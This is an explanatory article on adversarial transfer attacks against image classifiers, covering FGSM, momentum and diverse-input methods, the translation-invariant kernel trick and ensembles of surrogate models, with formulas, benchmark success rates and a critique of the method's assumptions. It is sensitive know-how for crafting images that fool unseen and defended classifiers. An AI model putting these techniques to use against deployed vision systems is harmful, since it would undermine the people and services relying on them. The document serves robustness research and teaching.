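# Translation-invariant ensemble attacks on image classifiers and why they are hard to defend against

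## What is a transfer attack on an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "walking stick". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier returns the wrong label. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a classifier they have to make an adversarial example that will fool another classifier they have never seen. The translation-invariant ensemble attack is a transfer attack in which the attacker looks for one small change that fools several known classifiers at once and still works when the picture shifts by a few pixels.

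The idea goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013), which showed that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make a deep network misclassify an image. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. Researchers now call this transferability. Without it, an attacker would need access to every system they wanted to fool.

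### The perturbation budget

A digital colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any of these numbers may change. If x is the original image and x^adv the altered one, the rule is

$$\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

where the left side stands for the largest change to any single value. Most of the literature on transfer attacks sets ε to 16, about 6% of the full range.

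Within that limit, the attacker looks for the image that maximises the classifier's loss J(x^adv, y), which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y. This attack is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. Targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, are much harder to transfer. In a 2017 competition described below, the best untargeted entry fooled the submitted defences 78% of the time and the best targeted entry 40%.

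Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes are enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, raises the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. Random noise of the same size changes the total far less, because its effects mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow et al. argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

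### From surrogate to victim

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and every parameter, from two kinds of black-box attack. In the first, the attacker can send the model inputs and see its outputs. In the second, the attacker cannot query the model at all while making the adversarial example. Transfer attacks belong to the second kind, the most restrictive setting for the attacker.

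Suppose an attacker wants an unknown classifier, the victim model, to mislabel a photograph of a walking stick. The attacker downloads Inception-v3, a public network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, to use as a surrogate model. The attacker runs the photograph through the surrogate and computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to change each value in the image to increase the surrogate's error. The attacker changes the image accordingly, perhaps repeating this a few times, and then gives the finished image to the victim model. The victim returns a label, but the attacker doesn't use it to improve the perturbation. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of a walking stick, attacked this way, that fooled both Inception-v3 and the unseen networks it was tested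 on.

An attacker who can query the victim model can, for instance, use its outputs to train a copy and then attack the copy. Dong, Liao and colleagues argue in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) that this takes a very large number of queries on large datasets, as well as the victim's full confidence scores, which real systems may not give out. A transfer attack needs neither the queries nor the scores, but it is unreliable. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the share of adversarial examples that transfer can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors. Much of the research since then has tried to raise that share.

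### One step, ten steps and momentum

The oldest of the relevant methods is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes one step, as large as the budget allows:

$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so nearly every value in the image moves by exactly ε. In a well-known example, a perturbation no bigger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave a picture of a panda.

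One large step relies on the gradient at the original image, and that gradient may be a poor guide by the time the image has moved 16 units away. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method) therefore takes T smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\big\},\qquad x_0=x.$$

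The Clip operation pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge.

Iterative attacks fool the surrogate more often than single-step attacks do, but they tend to transfer less well to other models. When Dong and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception-v3, FGSM fooled it on 72.3% of images and ten steps of I-FGSM fooled it on 100%. They then tested the same adversarial images on Inception-v4, a related network not used in the attack, where FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of images and I-FGSM on 22.8%. When they varied the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten, transfer declined gradually as the steps increased.

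One explanation for why I-FGSM's images transfer poorly is that the attack overfits the surrogate. Different networks learn similar but not identical boundaries between classes, so near any given image, each network makes some errors that others do not. I-FGSM greedily follows the surrogate's gradient and can easily settle on one of these errors, producing an image that fools the surrogate but not other networks. FGSM fits the surrogate too loosely to fool it reliably, but the perturbations it finds are less specific to that model.

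The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM) tries to get the benefits of both. It keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\cdot g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\},$$

starting from g₀ = 0. The division rescales each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because gradients vary a lot in size from step to step. The decay factor μ sets how much of the past to keep. At μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM again, while at μ = 1, roughly where transfer peaked in the experiments, every earlier gradient counts in full.

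With momentum, a ten-step attack still fooled Inception-v3 on every image, and the success rate on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8%. Dong and colleagues (2017) measured the angle between successive updates and found that momentum kept the direction steadier, which they think helps the image escape regions that fool only the surrogate. They also suggest that when successive steps point in similar directions, fewer of them cancel out, so the total perturbation is larger even though no single value exceeds the budget, and a larger perturbation may transfer better. The angle measurements are consistent with both explanations.

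### Diverse inputs

The diverse-inputs method (DIM) also aims to reduce this overfitting. People who train classifiers often resize, crop or rotate the training pictures so that the network cannot memorise them, and Xie and colleagues applied this idea to the attack. Before computing each gradient, with probability p, they resize the current image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then pad it with zeros to 330 by 330, placing the picture at random within the frame. They compute the gradient on this altered copy but apply the update to the current image. They also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding transferred best. Several of them had earlier proposed the same random resizing and padding as a defence.

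Raising the probability p of transforming the image improves transfer but somewhat reduces success on the surrogate. At p = 0 the attack is unchanged, and at p = 1 the surrogate receives only transformed images. With ε = 15 and p = 0.5, Xie and colleagues raised I-FGSM's success rate on Inception-v4, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, from 14.8% to 35.5%. Momentum alone gave 36.6%, and combining it with the transformations gave 63.9%, so the two methods seem to fix partly different problems. In later work, "DIM" usually means the version with momentum.

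These results are old, but their ordering still holds. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The figures below are success rates in percent for images made on the surrogate ResNet-50. ViT is a vision transformer, which has quite a different design from ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
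|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| DIM (with momentum) | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 |

FGSM actually did better on VGG-16 than on the model it was computed for.

Diverse inputs do not always help, though. *The Scissors Effect*, a paper from June 2026, reports that random transformation can make transfer worse when the surrogate is itself robust to adversarial examples, and that resizing causes most of the harm. The surrogates in the table and in the original translation-invariant experiments are ordinary networks that were not trained to be robust.

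### The usual test

Most of these attacks are tested on the same 1,000 images, which come from a competition that Google Brain ran at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran them against each other. Kurakin and colleagues wanted images that no competitor's model could have trained on, so they collected new ones, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released the 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring. Papers usually call the development set "ImageNet-compatible" because its labels come from ImageNet's categories.

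In the competition, the budget varied between 4 and 16 across batches of images. Most later papers fix it at 16. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) used a budget of ε = 16, ten steps of 1.6, a decay factor of 1.0 and, for DIM, a transformation probability of 0.7. Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the same budget, number of steps and step size but shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels.

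### What counts as a success

The success rate is the share of attacked images that the victim misclassifies. For N images,

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big],$$

where f is the victim and the bracket counts 1 if its label is wrong and 0 if it is right.

This formula counts every misclassified picture as a success for the attack, including those the victim already got wrong before the attack. If a defence mislabels 150 of the 1,000 originals, an attack that changes nothing would score 15%. Two of the papers above, Dong and colleagues (2017) and Xie and colleagues, avoid this problem by using only pictures that every network in the test classified correctly, on the grounds that attacking the rest is "less meaningful". The competition score did not adjust for these existing errors, and neither do the definitions in Dong and colleagues (2019)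 and Wang and colleagues.

This probably matters most for defended models, which often give up some accuracy on clean pictures. One victim in the 2026 benchmark had undergone adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. FGSM scored 40.0% against it, I-FGSM 39.7%, MI-FGSM 40.6% and DIM 41.4%. The same four attacks ranged from 36.5% to 71.0% on VGG-16. When the success rate barely differs between weak and strong attacks, the most likely reason is that the model already misclassified many of the pictures, although the same pattern would appear if almost any perturbation were enough to make it misclassify a certain group of them. The difference between two attacks on the same victim is safer to interpret than either success rate alone.

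### Two meanings of "ensemble"

Dong and colleagues (2019) use the word "ensemble" for two different things. In their description of the translation-invariant method (TI), it means a set of images, made up of the original picture and copies shifted by a few pixels. The attacker optimises one perturbation over all of them, in practice by smoothing the gradient with a kernel. In their strongest experiments, "ensemble" means a set of models, in this case four surrogates attacked at the same time. An attacker can use either kind of ensemble without the other.

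A translation-invariant ensemble attack combines the translation-invariant method with gradients computed on several surrogate models. The usual version, TI-DIM, also uses diverse inputs and momentum. At each of the ten steps, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the current image, runs it through all the surrogates, computes one gradient from their combined output, smooths it and adds it to a running total. The attacker then changes each pixel value by 1.6 in the direction of the total's sign. When Dong and colleagues (2019) computed TI-DIM on four surrogates, it fooled eight published defences 82% of the time on average. Computed on Inception-v3 alone, it fooled them between 37% and 47% of the time, depending on the defence.

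## How does the translation-invariant attack work?

Dong and colleagues (2019) designed the translation-invariant method after noticing that defended models rely on different parts of an image than ordinary networks do. They suspected that earlier attacks failed against these defences because the perturbations depended too closely on one surrogate model's gradient at one exact position. To reduce that dependence, they optimised the perturbation over shifted copies of the image.

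### The objective

Write T_ij(x) for the image x shifted by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, so that the pixel at position (a, b) of the shifted image is the one that stood at (a − i, b − j) before. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,J\big(T_{ij}(x^{adv}),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

Both i and j run from −k to k, where k is the largest shift in pixels, and the weight w_ij sets how much each copy counts. At k = 0 the only copy is the image itself, so the attack is the same as the ordinary one. At k = 7, the value used for most published results, there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies.

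The attack shifts the picture and the perturbation together, because the attacker wants the finished image to still get a wrong label when all of it moves by a few pixels. The objective is a weighted sum of the losses on the shifted copies, so a very high loss on some copies can make up for a low loss on others, and some copies may not fool the surrogate.

### From 225 gradients to one

To take a step, the attacker needs the gradient of this total at the current image, x̂. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the attacker could handle the copies one at a time:

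$$\nabla_x\Big(\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}J(T_{ij}(x),y)\Big)\Big|_{x=\hat x}=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x),y)\Big|_{x=\hat x}.$$

Consider one of these terms. Shifting an image changes where its pixels are and leaves their values alone, so the pixel at (a, b) of the original affects the loss only through position (a + i, b + j) of the copy. To find how the loss responds to the original pixels, the attacker can compute the gradient on the shifted copy and then move that gradient back by the same amount. In symbols, this is the chain rule:

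$$\nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x),y)\Big|_{x=\hat x}=T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\Big|_{x=T_{ij}(\hat x)}\Big).$$

So far the derivation is exact, except for pixels that fall off the edge of the frame. But each copy needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so the attack computes 225 gradients per step, or 2,250 for a ten-step attack on one image.

The shortcut depends on an assumption. Dong and colleagues suppose that shifting the image by a few pixels barely changes the gradient:

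$$\nabla_x J(x,y)\Big|_{x=T_{ij}(\hat x)}\approx\nabla_x J(x,y)\Big|_{x=\hat x}.$$

Call the gradient on the right g. Every term of the sum now contains the same g, moved back by a different amount, and the total becomes

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,T_{-i,-j}(g)=W*g,\qquad W_{ij}=w_{-i,-j}.$$

The star stands for convolution, which replaces the value at each pixel with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights form a grid W, called the kernel, with 2k + 1 entries on each side. The minus signs rotate the kernel by 180 degrees, which makes no difference here because all the kernels that Dong and colleagues tried are symmetric.

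At each step, the attacker therefore computes one gradient, on the unshifted image, and convolves it with the kernel. A ten-step attack needs ten gradients instead of 2,250, and the convolution takes little computation compared with a pass through a large network. Shifting an image doesn't mix its colours, so the attacker convolves the gradient's red, green and blue values separately.

This changes only one line of the attacks in the previous section. The single-step version, TI-FGSM, is

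$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(W*\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

In the versions with momentum, including TI-DIM, the attacker blurs the gradient before rescaling it.

### A worked example

Take a row of five pixels with the gradient (3, −1, 2, −4, 1), and suppose the attacker considers shifts of at most one pixel. The unshifted image gets weight 1/2 and each of its two neighbours gets 1/4, so the kernel is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Beyond the ends of the row, the gradient counts as zero. The second value becomes

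$$\tfrac14(3)+\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac14(2)=0.75,$$

and the same sum at each position gives (1.25, 0.75, −0.25, −1.25, −0.5).

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient. Before smoothing they are +, −, +, −, +, so with a budget of 16 the attack would raise the first pixel by 16, lower the second by 16, and continue alternating. After smoothing they are +, +, −, −, −, so the attack raises the first two pixels and lowers the other three. Every pixel still moves by the full 16, because the sign function discards the size of the blurred gradient.

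The same thing happens on a full image, because all three kernels in the 2019 paper are products of a row part and a column part. Blurring in two dimensions therefore amounts to applying this one-dimensional operation along every row and then every column. With a 15 by 15 kernel, the averages for two adjacent pixels share 210 of their 225 inputs, so they usually have the same sign. The perturbation then consists of patches several pixels wide, which look smoother than the fine-grained noise that FGSM produces. Dong and colleagues show that the patches get smoother as the kernel grows.

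This kind of kernel is a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation across the image and removes fast variation. Away from the ends, the kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) leaves a constant gradient unchanged and reduces one that alternates between +1 and −1 to zero.

Smoothing weakens the attack on the surrogate. To a first approximation, the loss rises by the step size times the sum of the gradient values, each multiplied by the sign of the change at that pixel. With the unsmoothed signs, that sum is 3 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 11. With the smoothed signs, it is 3 − 1 − 2 + 4 − 1 = 3, because three of the five pixels now change in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss. The weakening was much smaller in practice than in this toy case. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with a 7 by 7 kernel, FGSM's success rate on that same network fell from 79.6% to 75.4%, and the difference was negligible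 for the ten-step attacks.

### The shape of the kernel

Dong and colleagues reasoned that larger shifts should get lower weights, so that the perturbation still works well on the unshifted image. They compared three kernels:

- The uniform kernel gives every shift the same weight, 1/(2k + 1)².
- The linear kernel gives shift (i, j) a weight proportional to (1 − |i|/(k + 1))(1 − |j|/(k + 1)), which falls steadily towards the edge. The kernel in the worked example is the one-dimensional linear kernel for k = 1.
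- The Gaussian kernel gives it a weight proportional to exp(−(i² + j²)/2σ²), a bell curve whose width depends on σ.

The adversarial examples were computed on Inception-v3 alone and tested on eight defended models. The figures below are attack success rates in percent, averaged over the eight models.

| Attack | No kernel | Uniform | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 24.8 |
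| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 26.8 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| DIM (with momentum) | 19.7 | 29.8 | 40.0 | 41.1 |

Even the uniform kernel, the simplest of the three, doubled FGSM's average success rate. But it was the weakest with every attack, and with DIM it trailed the others by more than ten points. The choice between the linear and Gaussian kernels matters much less. The linear kernel did better with FGSM, and the Gaussian did better with DIM by about one point. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so that one-point difference is weak evidence for either kernel. Dong and colleagues used the Gaussian for the rest of their experiments, and most later descriptions of the attack use it too.

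### How wide is the Gaussian?

The paper gives σ = k/√3 and states that this makes the kernel's radius 3σ, but the radius is then only √3σ ≈ 1.73σ. A radius of 3σ requires σ = k/3.

For the 15 by 15 kernel, where k = 7, the formula gives σ ≈ 4.04 and the stated radius gives σ ≈ 2.33. With the wider curve, an image shifted seven pixels along one axis gets 22% of the weight of the unshifted image, compared with about 1% with the narrower curve and 12.5% with the linear kernel. The printed formula may be a slip for k/3, or it may come from the standard deviation of a uniform distribution between −k and k, which is k/√3.

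Commonly used code seems to follow the stated radius. Torchattacks, a library of attack implementations, has a function that builds Gaussian kernels with a default length of 21 and a parameter called "nsig" set to 3. The name suggests the number of standard deviations from the centre to the edge, which would make σ = k/3. But the function belongs to the library's code for a different attack, so it is only indirect evidence of the width behind the 2019 results. Anyone reproducing those results from the paper's formula alone could use a noticeably stronger blur than the original experiments used. It is unclear how much this would change the success rates, although the uniform kernel's poor results suggest that putting too much weight on large shifts lowers them somewhat.

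### The size of the kernel

A 1 by 1 kernel leaves the gradient unchanged, and larger kernels take the method further from the ordinary attack. Dong and colleagues tried Gaussian kernels with sides from 1 to 21 pixels, in steps of two, and tested the resulting images on five of the eight defences. Success rose with kernel size, then levelled off beyond about 15 by 15, so they chose that size. Because σ grows with k, each larger kernel was also a wider bell curve, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of including more distant shifts from that of blurring more heavily.

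The best kernel size also depends on the victim network. For attacks on ordinary, undefended networks, Dong and colleagues used a 7 by 7 kernel, reasoning that such networks already rely on similar parts of the picture. The gains on these networks were less consistent. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, smoothing raised FGSM's success from 49.7% to 62.0% on VGG-16, but only from 35.9% to 37.3% on Inception-v4. With a 152-layer ResNet as the surrogate, adding the kernel to DIM raised success from 67.4% to 78.4% on VGG-16 but lowered it from 77.8% to 73.9% on Inception-v4.

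Later work has used kernels smaller than 15 by 15. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* combines them with a different update rule and a step size that changes during the attack to raise success rates further.

### Does the gradient really stay the same?

Every step after the chain rule depends on the assumption that small shifts barely change the gradient. Dong and colleagues call this assumption mild and justify it by the translation-invariance of convolutional networks, which should recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame. They acknowledge that real networks have this property only approximately, and assume it nearly holds for shifts of up to ten pixels.

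To check this, they shifted each of the 1,000 test images by −10 to 10 pixels horizontally and vertically, and ran all the copies through their four surrogate networks. For each network, they averaged the loss over the images at each shift and plotted the result as a surface. They concluded that the networks treat a slightly shifted image almost like the original, because the four surfaces were generally smooth.

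There are several problems with using this experiment to support the assumption. It measured the loss, but the derivation relies on the gradient. It also averaged over 1,000 images, so if a shift raised the loss sharply on half of them and lowered it just as sharply on the other half, the averaged surface would still look flat. Finally, the images were clean, whereas from the second step onwards the attacker computes gradients on perturbed images, many of which are near or past a boundary between two labels.

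Experiments on individual images suggest that the averaging may have hidden much of the effect of small shifts on individual predictions. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel and counted how often the network's top label changed. In one test, they shrank each picture until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The top label changed for up to about 30% of pictures. In another test, closer to how networks normally receive images, they cropped a square from each picture and moved the crop by one pixel. The label changed between 5% and 14% of the time for the three architectures whose figures they tabulate. The networks they tested included Inception-ResNet-v2, one of the four surrogates in the translation-invariant experiments.

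The lower range is probably the better guide here, because the pictures in the attack fill the frame. Azulay and Weiss also found that a one-pixel shift almost never changed the label when a picture closely resembled the training images, with its subject at the usual size and position. For unusual pictures, the rate of label changes approached 30% even with crops. So the assumption that a shift barely changes the loss may be reasonable for many test images and quite wrong for others. It also has to hold for shifts of seven pixels, not just one.

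The main cause is subsampling, in which a network shrinks its internal picture of the image by, for example, keeping only every second value. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example using max-pooling, a common way of subsampling. Max-pooling divides the signal into pairs and keeps the larger value of each, so (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). If the signal moves by one place, every pair contains a 1, and the result is (1, 1, 1, 1).

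A layer that keeps every second value responds consistently only to shifts that are a multiple of two pixels, and each further such layer doubles that multiple. According to Azulay and Weiss, the combined factor for Inception-ResNet-v2 is 60, so the network should be exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 possible shifts. None of the 224 shifted copies in a 15 by 15 kernel is shifted by one of these amounts.

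As a remedy, Zhang blurred the internal signal before each subsampling step. This made networks more consistent and slightly more accurate, but ResNet-50's consistency on ImageNet rose by at most 2.1 percentage points. When Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks with shrunken pictures, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinear operations after each blur, which can bring back the fast variation it removed.

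### What perfect invariance would imply

It would be natural to conclude that the method's derivation would be sound if only networks were more shift-invariant. In fact, perfect invariance would make the derivation fail in a different way. Suppose that shifting an image never changed the surrogate's loss at all, so that J(T_ij(x), y) = J(x, y) for every image and every shift. Taking the gradient of both sides and applying the chain rule from above gives

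$$\nabla_x J(x,y)\Big|_{x=T_{ij}(\hat x)}=T_{ij}\Big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\Big|_{x=\hat x}\Big).$$

When the image moves, the gradient moves with it. The assumption in the derivation is that the gradient stays where it is.

The five-pixel example shows that the assumption can fail completely even when shifting the image leaves the loss unchanged. If the image moves one pixel to the right and the gradient moves with it, the old gradient (3, −1, 2, −4, 1) becomes (?, 3, −1, 2, −4), where the first entry depends on what enters the frame. The new gradient has the opposite sign to the old one at all four positions that can be compared.

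Under perfect invariance, the full objective would also have no effect. Each term in the sum moves a gradient back by the distance the shift had moved it forward, so all 225 terms equal g. Because the weights add up to one, the weighted average is also g, so the kernel drops out and the result is the ordinary attack.

Researchers have since built networks with this property. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a subsampling method that makes a network perfectly invariant to circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one side of the image return on the other. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends this invariance to shifts of a fraction of a pixel. If the surrogate were such a network, the exact translation-invariant objective would add nothing under these shifts, but blurring the gradient would still change the perturbation.

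The assumption holds exactly for a model that is linear in the pixel values, since its gradient is the same at every image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly over small perturbations, which makes the assumption somewhat plausible for them too. But shifting a photograph by seven pixels can change the values along a sharp edge by far more than the 16 units the attacker is allowed, so a network that is nearly linear over the attacker's perturbations may not be nearly linear over the shift.

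Blurring the gradient still roughly doubles the attack's average success rate on defended models, as the table above shows. But the derivation is a weak reason to expect this result, because the blurred gradient may be a poor approximation to the gradient of the translation-invariant objective. The case for blurring rests on the measured success rates.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker who distrusts the assumption can avoid it by computing gradients on transformed images directly. This is the approach of Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They call it expectation over transformation (EOT), and it predates the translation-invariant method. They wanted adversarial examples that would survive in the physical world, where the camera's angle, distance and lighting keep changing. They chose a distribution 𝒯 of possible transformations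 and looked for an image x′ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))-\lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big].$$

The first part is the log-probability that the classifier gives to a chosen wrong label y_t after the transformation t. The second part penalises visible differences between the altered and original images after the same transformation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The translation-invariant objective has much the same structure, but its only transformations are shifts, and it uses the weights w_ij in place of probabilities. It is also untargeted, and it sets a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, where EOT uses a penalty.

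The two methods differ most in how they compute the gradient. At every step, an EOT attacker applies new random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 views. Because rendering was slow, they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step, so at least eight views were new each time. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library for attacks and defences, describes the same procedure as averaging predictions and gradients over a set number of random transformations.

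The extra computation lets the attacker handle almost any transformation that can be simulated and differentiated. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 flat images to withstand a mixture of rescaling, rotation, changes in brightness, noise and shifts. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of random transformations. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The kernel shortcut would not work for most of these changes. A rotation, for instance, moves pixels near the edge further than pixels near the centre, so no single kernel can represent it. Dong and colleagues chose shifts because they lead to an efficient algorithm.

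Athalye and colleagues computed their images on Inception-v3 and tested them on the same network, so they measured robustness to a change of viewpoint, not how well EOT transfers to other models. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, used shifts only to make perturbations less specific to one surrogate.

The two approaches can share an objective, though. At each step, an attacker could draw 20 random shifts with probabilities w_ij and average the 20 gradients after moving each one back into place. This average would be a noisy estimate of the true gradient of the translation-invariant objective, and it would become more accurate with more shifts. The kernel method's error does not shrink this way because it comes from the assumption, not from sampling. Comparing the two on the same defences would help show whether the gains come from the shifted copies or from the blur.

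The published results already contain a rough version of that comparison, because the diverse-inputs method (DIM) works much like EOT with one sample per step. Its random padding can shift the picture by up to 31 pixels, and the attacker computes the gradient through that change, so an attack with DIM and momentum already combines gradients from several shifted copies. Adding the kernel to DIM still raised the average success rate from 19.7% to 41.1%. This suggests that the blur contributes something that averaging over shifts does not, although the comparison isn't clean, since DIM also rescales the picture and uses at most ten random placements in a ten-step attack.

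## How does attacking several models at once work?

Attacking several models makes a perturbation depend less on the peculiarities of one network, just as optimising over shifted copies makes it depend less on the exact position of the picture. The attacker runs the same image through every surrogate, combines their outputs into one loss and follows the gradient of that loss. An image that fools four networks is less likely to exploit an error that only one of them makes, so it is more likely to fool a fifth.

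Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested this idea with three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took 100 images that all five networks classified correctly, altered them to fool four of the networks, and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each network in turn. The left-out network classified at most 6% of the altered images correctly. When they attacked only one network, the others classified between 5% and 39% correctly.

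The difference was larger for targeted attacks. With one surrogate, another network gave the chosen wrong label to no more than 4% of the images, while with four surrogates, the left-out network gave it to between 11% and 46%. Liu and colleagues (2016) also sent their images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged its labels to be close to the target for 18% of the ensemble's images, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone.

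In the untargeted ensemble attack, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value was about 17, which is more than is possible under the budget of ε = 16 usual in later papers. But the single-model attacks used even larger changes, about 23, so perturbation size does not explain the ensemble's advantage.

### Three ways to combine the outputs

A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the usual cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. The attacker can average the surrogate models' logits, probabilities or losses.

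Write l_k(x) for the logits of surrogate k, p_k(x) for the probability it gives to the correct label y, and w_k for its weight. The weights are not negative and add up to one. Liu and colleagues (2016) averaged the probabilities, which for an untargeted attack with cross-entropy gives

$$J_{\text{prob}}=-\log\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)\Big).$$

Dong and colleagues (2017) proposed averaging the logits instead, and compared this with averaging the losses:

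$$J_{\text{logit}}=-\log\Big[\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,l_k(x)\Big)\Big]_y,\qquad J_{\text{loss}}=-\sum_k w_k\log p_k(x).$$

The choice affects how much each surrogate contributes to the gradient. Suppose there are only two labels and two equally weighted surrogates. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and model B gives it 60%. Let the margin m_k be the correct label's logit minus the other label's, so that p_k = 1/(1 + e^(−m_k)). A's margin is then 4.60 and B's is 0.41. The attacker wants to lower both margins, and the rate at which the combined loss rises as margin k falls is

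- w_k(1 − p_k) for loss fusion,
- w_k p_k(1 − p_k) / Σ_j w_j p_j for probability fusion, and
- w_k(1 − p̄) for logit fusion, where p̄ is the probability that corresponds to the average margin.

For the two models, these rates are:

| What the attacker averages | Model A (99% sure) | Model B (60% sure) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.005 | 0.200 | 1 to 40 |
| Probabilities | 0.006 | 0.151 | 1 to 24 |
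| Logits | 0.038 | 0.038 | 1 to 1 |

Cross-entropy is almost flat where a model is confident and right. When an attack on two models uses loss or probability fusion, the confident model therefore has almost no influence on the direction of the step, even though it is harder to fool. Logit fusion averages the margins before computing the loss, so both models influence the step equally.

Now suppose the attack has pushed B's probability for the correct label down to 1%, while A's is still 99%. Loss fusion weights B 99 times as heavily as A, so nearly all the attacker's effort goes into a model that is already wrong. Probability fusion now weights the two equally, and it would weight A more heavily if B's probability fell further.

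Logit fusion has a weakness too, because networks can produce logits on quite different scales and one with larger logits can dominate the attack. The gradient with respect to the pixels also depends on how strongly each model's margin responds to changes in the image. If A's margin is eleven times B's only because all of A's logits are larger, A's gradient will be about eleven times larger too.

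Dong and colleagues (2017) argued that logits preserve the finer detail of each model's output. According to *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020), logit fusion worked better in their experiments than the other two methods. Dong and colleagues (2019) used logit fusion to attack eight defences, giving equal weight to each of four surrogate models.

### When the surrogates disagree

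Even if all surrogates count equally, their gradients may point in different directions. Liu and colleagues (2016) found that the angles between the gradients of their five networks were close to 90 degrees for most images. If four gradients are equally long and exactly perpendicular, their average is half as long as each and lies at 60 degrees to each. With 64 such gradients, the average is an eighth as long and lies at 83 degrees, so a step along it does little to fool any particular surrogate.

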